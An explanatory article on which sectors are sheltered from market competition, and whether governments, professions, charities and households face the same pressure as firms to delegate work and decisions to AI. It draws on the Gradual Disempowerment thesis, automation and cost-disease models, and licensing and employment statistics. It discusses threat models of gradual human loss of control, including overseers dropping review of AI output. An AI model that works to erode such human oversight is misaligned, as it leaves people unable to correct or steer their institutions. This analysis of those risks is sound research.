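# Sheltered and non-market sectors and the competitive pressure to delegate to AI

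## What it means for a sector to be sheltered from competition

A sheltered sector is a part of society whose members need little or no success in market competition to survive. Tax offices, state schools, courts, most charities and all households are sheltered. Professions such as dentistry are partly sheltered, because the law closes them to outsiders. In an exposed sector, such as car manufacturing, a firm that falls behind its rivals shrinks or closes. Economists have used the distinction since the 1960s to explain wages and prices. It matters for artificial intelligence because one account of how people might lose control of their societies is based largely on competition, and much of society does not compete in the ordinary way.

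In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence over economies and states without a coup by an AI system or a sudden jump in what AI can do. Economies and states serve people tolerably well today, they argue, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because neither can run without human labour and thought. This dependence may matter more than the votes, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI takes over the work and the decisions, both kinds of influence weaken, and Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become irreversible.

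Firms face competitive pressure when an organisation that does not adopt a cheaper or faster method risks losing customers, funds or its existence to one that does. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. A company can copy such a system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. A company that insists on strict human oversight then has costs that its rivals don't. It loses ground to them, and the firms that survive are the ones that delegated, even if nobody wanted that result. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, had already described the process as a kind of natural selection and applied it to countries as well as companies.

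*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this type, with Kulveit and colleagues as a leading case, assume uninterrupted technological progress. Sheltered sectors raise a different doubt, which would remain even if progress never slowed. AI may be just as cheap and capable in a tax office as in a bank, but a tax office that keeps its human examiners does not lose taxpayers to a faster one next door. Competition therefore does not remove cautious tax offices as it removes cautious firms. If that is right, government, the professions, charities and families could keep people in charge for longer than firms do, perhaps much longer. Whether they would depends on what else pushes them towards AI.

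### Degrees of delegation

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system do work or make decisions that a person previously handled. It comes in degrees, and an office that processes disability benefit claims could stop at any of them.

| Degree | What the AI system does | What the official does |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Summarises the file or writes the letter | Decides the claim and corrects the text |
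| Recommending | Proposes to grant or refuse | Decides, with the proposal in view |
| Deciding with review | Grants or refuses | Checks all the decisions, or a sample, and can reverse them |
| Deciding without review | Grants or refuses | Nothing, in the ordinary case |

In practice the degrees overlap. An official who has ninety seconds for each recommendation is hardly deciding anything, whatever the formal procedure. Delegation also tends to move down the table over time. Hendrycks describes overseers who check an AI system's output carefully at first, find nothing to correct for months or years, and then drop the checks for the sake of efficiency.

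Evidence about AI use in offices, schools and homes mostly concerns drafting and, less often, recommending. Even if nine in ten officials in a ministry use a chatbot, officials may still make every decision. Drafting and recommending may still cause harm, however. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who keep the formal power to legislate but turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. The AI would only be drafting or recommending at each step, but the steps together could leave the politicians with little to contribute.

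The degree of delegation also differs from the loss of control. People have always handed decisions to others while keeping the means to change the goals, the rules and the person in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) places the existential danger in the permanent loss of those means, not in AI performing tasks that people used to perform. On this view, a benefits office can let AI decide claims without review, under a legislature that is able and willing to switch the AI off, and still be less worrying than an office whose staff sign every form but could no longer work out a claim themselves.

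### Kinds of protection

Protection from competition takes at least four forms, and an organisation can have one without the others.

A public library has protected income, meaning that its money comes from taxes, grants, gifts or endowments instead of sales won against rivals. It loses no revenue when readers switch to an online bookshop. However, it is vulnerable to decisions by the council that pays for it, and tax funding does not stop the council or the chief librarian from replacing the enquiry desk with a chatbot.

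A dentist is in nearly the opposite position. The law provides restricted entry, meaning that people and systems without a licence can't offer the service, but it doesn't guarantee the dentist an income. Patients can switch to another licensed dentist who uses AI to read X-rays, fits in more appointments and charges less. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If so, a licence protects the dentist from autonomous AI but not from the earlier competition with licensed dentists who use AI assistants.

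Some entry rules give more protection than this. Draft rules for the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring economies, distinguish permits that depend on passing a test from permits that cap the number of operators. The UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts Sector Accounts Chapters* (2025), which reproduces the drafts, gives taxi and casino permits as the standard examples of a cap. In one example, a casino pays 12 for a three-year permit that it expects to bring monopoly profits of 7 a year. The permit is worth 21 on the first day because it keeps rival casinos out. A licence that anyone may earn by passing an exam creates no such asset, at least in principle, because it protects its holder only from people who haven't qualified.

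The economists who coined the terms "sheltered" and "exposed" knew that protecting a group does not necessarily protect its members. Aukrust (1977), in *Inflation in the Open Economy*, recounts that Norway's statistics bureau introduced the terms in 1962 to separate industries that faced strong foreign competition from those that did not. Construction, power generation and most services counted as sheltered. When their costs rose, they could raise prices together without losing the market to foreigners, whereas exporters had to accept the world price. Aukrust adds that firms inside a sheltered industry may still compete on price with each other. A bakery with no foreign competitors can be driven out of business by the bakery across the street, so for the question about AI it counts as exposed. Slow productivity growth is also weak evidence that an industry lacks rivals. Between 1957 and 1969,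 output per worker rose by 6.3 percent a year in Norway's exposed industries and by 2.4 percent in the sheltered ones, but Aukrust attributes the difference to technology, since exporters relied on machinery and mass production.

The third form of protection applies to a task through a reserved human role, meaning a law or contract that requires a person to perform or decide something. In many countries, for example, a doctor must certify a death, however good the software is. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests a stronger version, a categorical bar on AI in fields that call for irreducibly human judgment, such as criminal sentencing and asylum. Such a rule can bind firms exposed to competition as easily as public bodies. If every competitor must pay for the same human decision and an inspector enforces the rule, no competitor gains by skipping it. But the protection covers little beyond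 the reserved act. If the law requires only a doctor's decision and signature, AI may still assemble the record and propose the cause of death, and fewer doctors may be needed to sign.

Households have a fourth kind of shelter, which depends on neither a law nor a funder. A family can keep spending two hours on a dinner that a restaurant could produce in twenty minutes. The draft chapters in the UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts 2025 full chapters* (2024) leave unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare out of measured production, partly because these activities are relatively isolated from markets. A household that decides to produce such a service also decides to consume it, so there is no separate customer who could go elsewhere. This isolation is a matter of habit and preference, however, because someone else could do the work. The drafts contrast such work with sleeping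 or taking exercise, where paying a substitute would defeat the purpose.

### Market and non-market output

Official statistics distinguish market from non-market output, which looks like a ready-made measure of shelter. The United Nations draft of the 2025 accounting rules defines market output as what producers sell at economically significant prices, meaning prices that have a real effect on how much producers supply and how much buyers want. Non-market output is what governments and nonprofit bodies supply free, or at prices too low to have that effect. They cannot bill individuals for some services, such as national defence, and prefer not to charge for others, such as state schooling.

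Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025) applies the definition to public bodies in two steps. Statisticians first check whether there are buyers other than government, whether suppliers had to bid against one another, and whether the body has any reason to adjust what it supplies. To count as a market producer, a body that passes must also cover more than half its production costs from sales over several years, usually at least three. Its legal form does not affect the classification. Britain's medicines regulator charges drug companies fees that cover the full cost of its inspections and licences, but it counts as non-market because the companies cannot get these services elsewhere. The Crown Commercial Service, a government purchasing agency funded mainly by a levy on its customers, counts as a market producer because those customers can use other suppliers.

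So far the line between market and non-market producers seems to follow exposure to rivals fairly well. One reason to expect this is the soft budget constraint, the expectation that a funder will cover an organisation's losses rather than let it close. The United Nations' draft chapter *General government and the public sector* describes a non-market producer as one whose budget constraint is very soft, so that it is unlikely to react to economic conditions as a market producer would.

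But some non-market producers face competition, and some market producers have hardly any rivals. Under the IMF's *GFSM 2014 update Proposed Recommendations Document*, a 2026 proposal for revising the rules on government finance statistics, a monopoly position, regulated tariffs and public service duties would not be enough on their own to make a utility non-market. A water company can count as a market producer because its bills cover its costs, even though no household in its district can switch supplier. The ONS also classes Sheffield Forgemasters, a British state-owned steel firm, as a market producer, although it makes specialised defence components partly under contracts that it wins without competition.

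Other non-market bodies do face competition. Lump-sum government grants do not count as sales in the British test, so a public body or charity that must bid against others for every grant may have almost no sales and still close if it loses two rounds in a row. Most of the BBC is also non-market, though it competes with many rivals for its audience. Unpaid housework is neither market nor non-market output because it falls outside the production boundary, so a count of non-market output leaves out the most sheltered work.

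According to the United Nations draft, statisticians distinguish market from non-market output because they value the first at its selling price and the second at what it costs to produce. A government office that halves its costs by delegating work to AI will therefore appear, at current prices, to have halved its output, even if it settles as many claims as before.

### Why a state without rivals might still delegate

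Kulveit and colleagues list three incentives for states to adopt AI, none of which depends on market competition. Only one, geopolitical competition, involves a rival. A country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation may lose ground to countries that hand more power to AI, just as a firm may lose ground to its competitors. This pressure presumably weighs more on a defence ministry than on a municipal housing office.

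Administrative efficiency is a separate motive. AI systems can work around the clock, apply a policy consistently and put a new regulation into effect almost at once. They may cost a lot to install, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to be cheaper than human officials in the long run. A finance ministry with a deficit can find that attractive even without a foreign competitor. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions which treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck will rationally remove it, and that citizens will lose power even though they can still vote. This claim depends on institutions seeing judgment that way, and a court that regards the judge's reasoning as the service itself, rather than as a delay in delivering it, has much less to remove.

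Competition penalizes a firm that refuses to delegate work to AI when doing so would save money, whatever its managers believe. In a sheltered organization, someone has to choose to make the saving and someone else can block it, so adoption is likely to be slower and more uneven. But a sheltered agency that delegates badly may also carry on for years, whereas a firm would lose customers.

The remaining incentive is greater control. AI systems, provided that someone does control them, build no power base of their own, take no bribes and do not refuse orders on grounds of conscience. A government that finds its own officials an obstacle therefore has a reason to replace them, even if doing so saves no money and no other state is doing it. Kulveit and colleagues regard the discretion of those officials as much of what ties a state to the people it governs. States also attend to their citizens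 because they depend on their taxes, so if AI-run firms came to pay most of the tax, a government would have less reason to do so even if it kept all its human officials.

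## What economic models predict for sectors without competitors

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a formal model of the claim that competition drives automation. In the model, firms automate more than is good for them, even though they all foresee the damage. The model does not include public agencies or charities, but it separates the effect of competition from the appeal of cheap AI. This helps to work out how much of the pressure to automate an organisation without competitors might escape.

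### Automation among competing firms

The model describes one industry with N identical firms. At first, people do all the work for a wage w per task. Each firm then decides what share of its tasks to hand to AI at a lower cost c per task. Each task handed over puts one worker out of a job and saves the firm s = w − c. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and later ones cost more to integrate. The parameter k measures how steeply this integration cost rises.

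The workers are also customers. Those who lose their jobs recover part of their income from new work or benefits, and they would have spent only some of the rest on this industry's products. What remains, written ℓ, is the spending that the industry loses with each automated task. A firm that automates keeps the whole saving, but because the firms share the industry's revenue equally, it bears only ℓ/N of the loss. It stops when the next task would no longer pay, which gives

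share of tasks automated = (s − ℓ/N) / k.

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and automate only (s − ℓ) / k. When they decide separately, they over-automate by ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k, which is zero for a single firm and grows with the number of firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prove that this hurts owners as well as workers, because the lost sales exceed the savings from the extra automation.

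Their illustration assumes that AI costs 30 percent of the wage, and that workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 30 percent of any lost pay. If w and k both equal 1, each automated task saves 0.70 and reduces spending in the industry by 0.35. The last column below uses the same formula for AI that costs 80 percent of the wage.

| Number of firms | Share automated, AI at 30% of the wage | Share automated, AI at 80% of the wage |
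|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 2.5% |
| 7 | 65% | 15% |
| Very many | 70% | 20% |

A monopolist offered the expensive AI automates nothing, because it would lose 0.35 in sales on each automated task and save only 0.20 in wages. It starts to automate too once AI costs less than 65 percent of the wage, so even in this model, a lack of rivals preserves all human work only while AI is fairly expensive.

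In the basic version of the model, no firm is threatened with closure, and each firm's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. It would automate just as much if all its rivals gave up AI. Competition removes a reason to hold back on automation but doesn't penalize firms that do. An extension adds that penalty by assuming AI also produces more per task than a person, so a firm that automates more takes sales from the rest. Because all the firms do this, the gains cancel out, and the industry ends up more automated with no firm ahead. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect. It is closer to the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it disappears when there is only one firm.

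The monopoly case, N = 1, does not describe a tax office. The monopolist limits automation because it sells things to the people it would lay off, whereas a tax office sells nothing. If it replaces 500 examiners, the shops where they spent their pay lose sales. An office that minimised its costs would therefore ignore ℓ and automate 70 percent of its tasks in the first example, as much as a firm with countless rivals. The finance ministry would collect less tax, but probably not enough less to trace the loss to the examiners. A tax office could behave differently because nobody forces it to minimise costs, but the model does not cover this possibility because it assumes that every organisation maximises profit.

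Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas list other simplifications, namely that the model covers one industry and one period and treats all firms as alike. Some further omissions matter more for sheltered sectors. Each automated task eliminates a job, so the model excludes cases such as AI drafting letters for an official who stays. Nobody in the model values a human decision for its own sake, and no law requires one. "Too much" automation is defined by its effect on profits and wages, so the model doesn't cover who remains in control. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also acknowledge that layoffs have not yet reached the scale at which the predicted fall in profits would show up.

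### The cost disease

An organisation can come under pressure from the exposed sector without competing with it. Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) argues that the cost of city services rises because productivity rises elsewhere in the economy. Baumol wanted to explain why American cities kept running short of money even after reforming mayors looked for waste and corruption and found too little to account for the deficits.

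His model divides the economy in two. In one sector, which includes teaching, policing and live music, output per worker stays constant at a. In the other, which includes most manufacturing, it starts at b and grows at a rate r, so that after t years it is b·e^(rt). Labour is the only cost. Workers can move, so both sectors pay the same wage W. The cost of one unit of output is the wage divided by output per worker:

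slow sector: W / a  
fast sector: W / (b·e^(rt))  
ratio of slow to fast: (b / a)·e^(rt)

If wages change at the same rate in both sectors, they don't affect the ratio of a lesson's cost to a car's. The lesson still becomes steadily more expensive compared with the car, because productivity grows faster in car manufacturing. If wages also keep pace with productivity in car manufacturing, as Baumol assumed, a car costs the same every year and the relative increase comes entirely from the lesson's rising price.

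The outcome depends on how much people want the lesson. If buyers keep splitting their spending between the two sectors in the same proportions, they buy relatively less and less from the slow sector. Baumol thought this had already happened to hand-made furniture and large houses with servants, and was happening to the theatre. If people insist on keeping the ratio of lessons to cars, perhaps with government subsidies, workers have to move into the slow sector year after year. In the limit, nearly everyone works there, and growth in output per worker across the economy approaches zero.

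The model works the same way if the slow sector improves a little, because only the gap in productivity growth matters. Suppose AI raises productivity by 8 percent a year in exposed industries and by 1 percent in sheltered services, and the ratio of their outputs stays fixed. The relative cost of a sheltered service then rises by a factor of 1.08/1.01, or about 6.9 percent, each year and doubles in a little over ten years. If sheltered services initially employ 20 percent of workers, there is one sheltered worker for every four exposed ones. By the time the relative cost has doubled, there must be two for every four, which is 33 percent of workers. After twenty years, the share is nearly half. These growth rates are assumed and fairly extreme. At the rates Aukrust reported for Norway in the 1960s, doubling would take more than eighteen years.

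Because labour is the only cost and everyone earns the same, the share of workers in sheltered sectors equals the share of national income spent on sheltered services. If taxes fund these services, taxes have to rise from a fifth of national income to a third within about a decade.

Now suppose that the funder holds the service's share of income at 20 percent. After ten years, the same fifth of the workforce produces about 10 percent more, while the output of exposed industries has more than doubled. The service has therefore shrunk by almost half relative to everything else people can buy. A stricter funder might freeze the budget in money terms. Pay still rises by 8 percent a year, so after ten years the budget covers fewer than half the original staff, who deliver about half the original service. To keep up with the exposed industries on a fixed share of income, a sheltered service would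 also have to raise its productivity by 8 percent a year.

AI is the obvious candidate for raising productivity, and the funder can make the case for it even where there is no competitor. The think tank IPPR counted 39 mentions of productivity in the spending review that the Scottish government published alongside its 2026–27 budget. IPPR doubts that AI will speed up productivity growth in public services very much, and considers it irresponsible to plan public finances around large and sustained gains.

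Whether AI can relieve the cost disease depends on why productivity in these services grew slowly. Baumol argued that in some work, people are paying for the labour itself. A person who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours went into it, but parents care about the number of pupils per teacher, and a half-hour horn quintet needs five people for half an hour. Much government work is more like making the air conditioner, since hardly anyone who receives a tax refund minds how many officials handled it. If AI relieves the cost disease, it should do so first in claims, records and correspondence, and much later in nursing or primary teaching. Decisions such as those on asylum are harder to classify, because applicants don't care how much labour goes into the clerical part but may care a great deal that a person listened.

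### How well the model fits the data

In *Productivity growth in Europe*, Hennessy, Lawless and O'Connor tested Baumol's predictions on sixteen industries in sixteen European countries from 1995 to 2020. They found that prices rose faster where productivity grew slowly. An extra percentage point of labour productivity growth was associated with price growth about 0.18 points lower, or 0.41 points lower in a group of six core countries. Baumol's simple model implies price growth a full point lower, which is roughly what work by the economist William Nordhaus, cited by IPPR, found in American data.

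Some of this correlation may come from measurement error. When statisticians miss an improvement in the quality of a service, they overstate its price growth and understate its productivity. Hennessy and colleagues warn that these errors could be substantial in public services, where output is especially hard to value. Critics of Baumol make a related point about healthcare, which achieves far more per patient than it did in 1967. IPPR accepts the point but notes, following Baumol, that the services still have to be paid for.

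Wage growth showed no relation to an industry's own labour productivity growth, as one would expect if slow industries have to match pay elsewhere. The result was less clear with a broader measure of productivity that also counts capital. The assumption of a fixed ratio of outputs fit the data poorly. Industries with fast productivity growth also expanded their output faster, and changes in the mix of industries had little effect on overall growth. The rise from 20 to 33 percent depends on that fixed ratio, so it illustrates what a society would have to pay to keep its sheltered services in proportion to its other output, which European countries in this period seem mostly not to have tried to do.

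### Wages as the carrier

Baumol assumed that pay in the two sectors moves together. Aukrust described how this happens in a small trading country. World prices, the exchange rate and productivity determine how much the exposed industries have to divide between wages and profits. When profits are high, unions ask for more, employers resist less and firms bid against each other for workers. When profits are too low for exporters to compete, governments tend to restrain demand until wage growth slows. Wages in the exposed industries can therefore vary for a few years, but only within a range that Aukrust called a corridor. Pay in the sheltered industries then follows, partly because they hire from the same pool of workers and partly, in Norway, because the unions bargained centrally for similar treatment.

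In the last step, sheltered industries raise their prices. Aukrust calculated the effects that a 1 percent rise in all wages would have had in Norway in 1967. Sheltered industries outside farming would have raised their prices by 0.68 percent and their profits would have risen by 1 percent, while the profits of manufacturers competing with imports would have fallen by 3.5 percent. He assumed, with some support from the statistics, that sheltered firms set prices by adding a margin to their costs.

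A state school has to match the same wages but can't raise prices to cover them, so the council or the ministry bears the extra cost. Aukrust's model and Baumol's agree on this point. A boom in AI-assisted manufacturing could raise the cost of a school that has never bought any AI, and the council would see a budget problem with no visible connection to AI.

Danish collective agreements set this link by formula. Calmfors (2025) explains in *Pattern bargaining as a means to coordinate wages in the Nordic countries* that when pay in a part of the public sector has risen less than private pay, the agreement adds 80 percent of the difference, and when it has risen more, the agreement deducts 80 percent. If private pay rises by 5 percent and public pay by 3 percent, public employees later receive another 1.6 percentage points. Calmfors also cites two studies from 2020 which found that public pay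 moves back towards manufacturing pay after the two diverge.

The link between pay in exposed and sheltered sectors depends on institutions as well as economics, and it can weaken. Public-sector unions in Finland oppose letting exporters set the wage norm, and municipal unions there won a programme for 2023–27 worth up to five percentage points more than general pay increases. Calmfors also doubts that manufacturing is a particularly good leader, since a norm set by another sector might restrain wages equally well. But which sector leads hardly matters for whether pressure reaches sheltered employers, as long as pay moves together. Where wages are not coordinated through bargaining, workers changing jobs link pay across sectors as the Danish formula does, though probably more slowly and unevenly. A hospital may have to match fast-rising salaries for software engineers but face no such pressure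 over clerical staff, who have no better jobs to move to.

### If AI holds wages down

Baumol and Aukrust both assumed that productivity gains in exposed industries go largely to wages. AI might break that connection, because a firm that replaces its workers doesn't need to bid for them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this case in another extension of their model, in which layoffs push wages down, lower wages reduce the savings from AI, and automation slows. Automation could even stop if wages fell almost to the cost of the AI, but they regard this as a cure that works by impoverishing workers.

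Wage pressure on a sheltered employer would then ease or reverse. A council that lost accountants to banks in one decade could receive applications from redundant bank staff in the next. The Danish formula would lower public pay after private pay fell. Employing people would also become cheaper relative to using AI, so the financial case for replacing them would weaken just when it was strongest in theory.

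Much of a government's tax revenue comes from wages, so its revenue can fall even when AI raises total income. For example, a government that collects 30 percent of wages and 10 percent of profits, in an economy with wages of 60 and profits of 40, has revenue of 18 + 4 = 22. If AI raises total income by 30 percent, to 130, but wages fall to 30 and profits rise to 100, revenue falls by 14 percent, to 9 + 10 = 19.

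How bad this is for human officials depends on why wages fell. If everyone kept a job at half the pay, officials included, the government could hire far more officials with 19 than it did with 22 before. If half the workers lost their jobs and the rest kept their old pay, the government could hire fewer officials with 19, while many more people needed benefits. Only the second case would make the government look for ways to do without staff. A mixture seems likely, with falling pay in some occupations and lost jobs in others.

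A 1972 comment on Baumol's article, also called *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, made a milder version of the point. If a city's tax revenue grows more slowly than incomes, its finances get worse even when it provides only the same services. A government could tax profits more heavily, and in the example a rate of 13 percent would restore the lost revenue. But Baumol observed that no city acting alone can keep raising its taxes, because businesses and prosperous residents can leave. Owners of AI companies may be more mobile than those residents.

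So a public body's budget can tighten whether wages rise or fall, but the two cases look different from outside. When rising wages cause the pressure, revenue grows but the pay bill grows faster. When the cause is a weak tax base, revenue stagnates or shrinks while recruitment gets easier.

### Soft budgets and slack

A tight budget pushes an organisation towards AI only if the funder intends to enforce it. The Hungarian economist János Kornai based his account of socialist economies on the observation that funders often do not. According to Gérard Roland's summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), loss-making state firms never shut down, so they barely responded to prices, demanded more and more inputs, and caused general shortages.

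Economists also use the concept of a soft budget constraint widely to analyse market economies. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, reviewed the theories and compared them with work on other commitment problems. A ministry may announce that it will not rescue an overspending hospital, but when the hospital runs out of money in November, paying is easier than turning patients away, and the hospital's managers already know this in June. The second part of the article's Russian version, *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint (The Ending)* (2004), concludes that soft budget constraints can arise in any economic system.

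An organisation that barely responds to prices will barely respond when AI becomes cheap, which gives its human staff some protection. But Kornai's firms wanted more of every input, including new ones. A hospital with a soft budget might buy every AI system on offer and keep all its staff. It could then delegate a good deal of work to AI without saving money.

John Hicks suggested in 1935 that the best thing about being a monopolist is a quiet life. Harvey Leibenstein argued in 1966 that organisations with much the same staff and equipment achieve very different results, because people work less hard and less carefully when they are not under pressure. He called the shortfall X-inefficiency, and others call it managerial slack. A protected agency with slack can put off a difficult reorganisation for years. Replacing a claims department with AI, for example, means retraining people, fighting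 the union and answering for the mistakes, which a manager who wants a quiet life would rather avoid.

Slack lets an organisation refuse AI but doesn't give it a reason to. Slack also lets managers adopt AI for bad reasons, such as an interest in gadgets or a wish to appear modern, and keep a system that does not work. Officials who want a quiet life may also favour AI. An official who can have a dull report drafted in a minute, and whose employer will never check how the saved time is used, has a stronger motive to use AI than an employee whose firm would fill that time with another report. One might therefore expect organisations with slack to use AI for a lot of drafting, but to cut few posts and not increase output much.

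### Comparison with similar bodies

A funder who dislikes slack can create something like competition where there are no competitors. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, began from the problem that a regulated monopoly has little incentive to cut its costs if the regulator adjusts its price to match them. His solution was to pay each firm according to the costs of other, identical firms. In the basic rule, the price that a firm may charge equals the average unit cost of all the others, leaving out its own:

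price for firm i = (sum of the other firms' unit costs) / (N − 1).

The regulator also pays each firm a lump sum equal to the average amount the other firms spent on cutting their costs. The Japanese exposition *技術選択とヤードスティック競争* ("Technology choice and yardstick competition") adds that if the regulator cannot pay lump sums, the price has to cover average cost, including fixed costs. This gives the best result available without lump sums.

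It is essential that the payment leaves out the firm's own cost. If three licensing offices each spend 100 on a case, each receives 100 for it. If one of them starts using AI and cuts its cost to 70, it still receives 100, the average cost of the other two, and keeps 30. Each of the others now receives 85, the average of 100 and 70, and loses 15 on every case. If they copy the first office, all three will spend 70 and receive 70. The two slower offices faced the same pressure as firms whose rival has cut its price, even though no office took applicants from another.

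Shleifer showed that under this rule each firm chooses the socially efficient amount of cost-cutting, and he extended the result to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe. He cited a close real example in Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, which pays hospitals a set amount for each type of case. In theory, then, an organisation that has no rivals for its customers may still have to compete for its budget, though how strongly such comparisons work in practice is a separate question.

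One weakness of the rule is that it rewards what the funder measures. If the funder counts cost per case but not whether a person weighed the evidence, an office that drops human review simply appears more efficient. The rule also fails under a soft budget constraint, in which the funder rescues the two expensive offices. Finally, the offices may collude. In a model of two identical firms that repeatedly meet the same regulator, Chong and Huet (2006) found that collusion is harder to sustain if the regulator rewards a firm that tells the truth. An understanding among the three licensing offices that none will automate would keep every payment at 100, until one of them decided to automate for the extra 30.

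### Imitation and convenience

Sociologists have a different explanation for why organisations come to resemble each other, one that doesn't depend on savings or penalties. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field grow alike in part because those they depend on demand it, as when a ministry tells every agency to produce an AI strategy. They also copy respected organisations when nobody knows what works, because that choice is easy to defend. Professional training has a similar effect, since managers who took the same courses and read the same journals will choose the same solutions.

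Copying of this kind may be strongest where market competition is weakest. A firm can tell roughly from its sales whether an innovation was profitable. A university or a charity often has no comparable measure, so it has more reason to look at what others are doing. This uncertainty may also lead it to adopt the name and appearance of a practice without much of the substance, for instance by putting a chatbot on its home page while staff handle cases exactly as before. Imitation could also spread refusal to delegate to AI. If the most admired hospitals insisted on human diagnosis, others might follow them without considering the cost.

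Convenience is the simplest explanation for delegating to AI. A teacher with thirty reports to write can use a chatbot at home on Sunday evening, however the school is funded. No one has compared the school with another, and perhaps the head doesn't know. This kind of adoption depends on the person doing the task and how tedious it is, so a sector's shelter from competition does not prevent it. However, individuals can delegate only their own work. A benefits official may let AI draft letters and even suggest decisions, but she cannot abolish her own post.

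### Rival predictions

Each of these accounts could explain why a sheltered organisation starts to use AI, but their predictions differ about which organisations will use it most and what else will happen at the same time.

| Main source of delegation | Where AI use should be greatest | What else one should see |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of closure | Exposed firms, and public or charitable bodies that must win their income | Organisations that refuse AI close or shrink; well-protected bodies adopt late |
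| Wages and tight budgets | Services with large pay bills and enforced spending limits | AI use follows budget cuts, and posts disappear |
| Comparison by funders | Bodies paid or ranked by the costs of similar bodies | AI use rises after one such body cuts its costs; unmeasured quality falls |
| Imitation | Bodies with prominent neighbours that use AI | Many strategies and trials, with little relation to savings |
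| Convenience | People with a lot of routine writing, in any sector | Informal use before official approval; staffing hardly changes |

Counting AI users does little to distinguish the possible reasons for adopting AI. If officials use AI about as much as bank employees do, that kind of use does not require the threat of closure, but convenience, imitation or budget pressure could still explain it. The timing of adoption is more informative. If budget pressure drives adoption, a council that receives an unexpected grant should slow down its plans for AI, whereas if convenience drives it, staff would carry on as before. A body with a soft budget constraint should add AI to its existing costs. Reforms that forced public services to compete with each other also provide a test, because they changed the pressure on an organisation while its work stayed much the same.

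How much agencies delegate to AI may distinguish the accounts better than how much they use it. Convenience easily explains why officials would let AI draft documents, and explains fairly well why they would let it recommend decisions. It does not explain why an agency would formally abolish human review, since reviewers rarely ask for that. An agency has a clear reason to abolish review if it has to cut its pay bill or if its funder compares cost per case. Convenience can still make review perfunctory while the rules require it, so researchers would need to know how often officials overrule the AI and how long they spend on each case, as well as whether the rules still require review.

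## How large the sheltered sectors are

No statistical office counts sheltered sectors as such, so their size has to be estimated from counts of government employees, licence holders, charity jobs and, in some countries, unpaid household work. These groups overlap. For example, a teacher at a state school is a government employee and usually holds a licence. American statistics are detailed enough to remove most of the overlap, but European statistics allow only a rough range for the total.

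### Government

The OECD reports that general government employed an average of 18.4 percent of workers across its member countries, mostly rich democracies, in 2023. General government covers non-market public bodies, such as ministries, councils and state schools. The share was 30.1 percent in Norway and 28.2 percent in Sweden, but below 10 percent in Chile, Japan and Korea.

A country can have a low share of public employees and still shelter its public services from competition. In some countries most doctors, teachers and emergency workers are public employees, while in others they work for private or nonprofit organisations within a publicly funded system. A nurse who moves from a state hospital to a private one is no longer counted, even if public money still pays for her work. Whether her new employer is sheltered depends on how hard it has to compete for patients or contracts, which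 employment figures don't show.

Government's average share of total employment rose by 0.3 percentage points between 2019 and 2023, because government employment grew by 1.6 percent a year and total employment by 1.1 percent. The share rose by 1.1 points in Britain and fell by 0.9 points in France.

OECD's *Government at a Glance 2023* (2023) puts government's share of American employment at 15.0 percent in 2021. *Certification and licensing status of the employed by industry*, a US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) table based on a household survey, gives a somewhat lower 13.5 percent for 2024, or 21.8 million federal, state and local government workers. Only about a third of government workers are in public administration, which includes tax offices, courts and police forces. Of the 21.9 million government workers BLS counted in 2025, 7.9 million worked in public administration, 8.8 million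 in education, 1.8 million in health and social care, and 1.4 million in transport and utilities.

### Licence holders

In the same household survey, 34.9 million employed Americans, or 21.6 percent of workers, held an occupational licence in 2024. This excludes certificates from private bodies. Because the survey records whether people hold a licence, the total may include people whose current job doesn't require one, such as a trained nurse who now manages a restaurant.

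Cramer and Nunn (2025) report in *What new data tell us about the growth of occupational licensure* that the share has stayed near 22 percent since 2016. One estimate puts it at about 5 percent in the 1950s. The share rose partly because states licensed more occupations and partly because employment moved into services, where licences are common. States rarely drop a licensing requirement. Between 1950 and 2020, an occupation that required a licence in one year still required it the next year 99.9 percent of the time.

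Estimates of the share of jobs that require a licence depend somewhat on the survey. OECD's *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (2024) cites American research from the early 2010s that found 25 percent of jobs required a state licence, or 29 percent when local and federal licences were included. It also cites an Australian figure of about 18 percent.

The European Union's figure is almost the same as the American one. The European Commission's *The implementation of Directive 2005/36/EC* (2026) reports that about 22 percent of employed people work in a regulated profession, and that member states regulate more than 5,700 professions between them. The 5,700 figure counts an occupation again for each country that regulates it, so there are fewer distinct occupations. The 22 percent figure is old, since it comes from telephone interviews with 26,640 people in spring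 2015. Koumenta and Pagliero analysed those interviews in *Measuring Prevalence and Labour Market Impacts of Occupational Regulation in the EU* and found shares from 14 percent in Denmark to 33 percent in Germany. Licences were more common among plant and machine operators (35 percent), a category that includes drivers, than among professionals (26 percent).

The government employed 27.3 percent of Danish workers in 2023. Government workers and licence holders together could make up anywhere from 27 to 41 percent of workers, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The lower figure applies if every licence holder works for the government, and the higher figure applies if none do.

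### Charities

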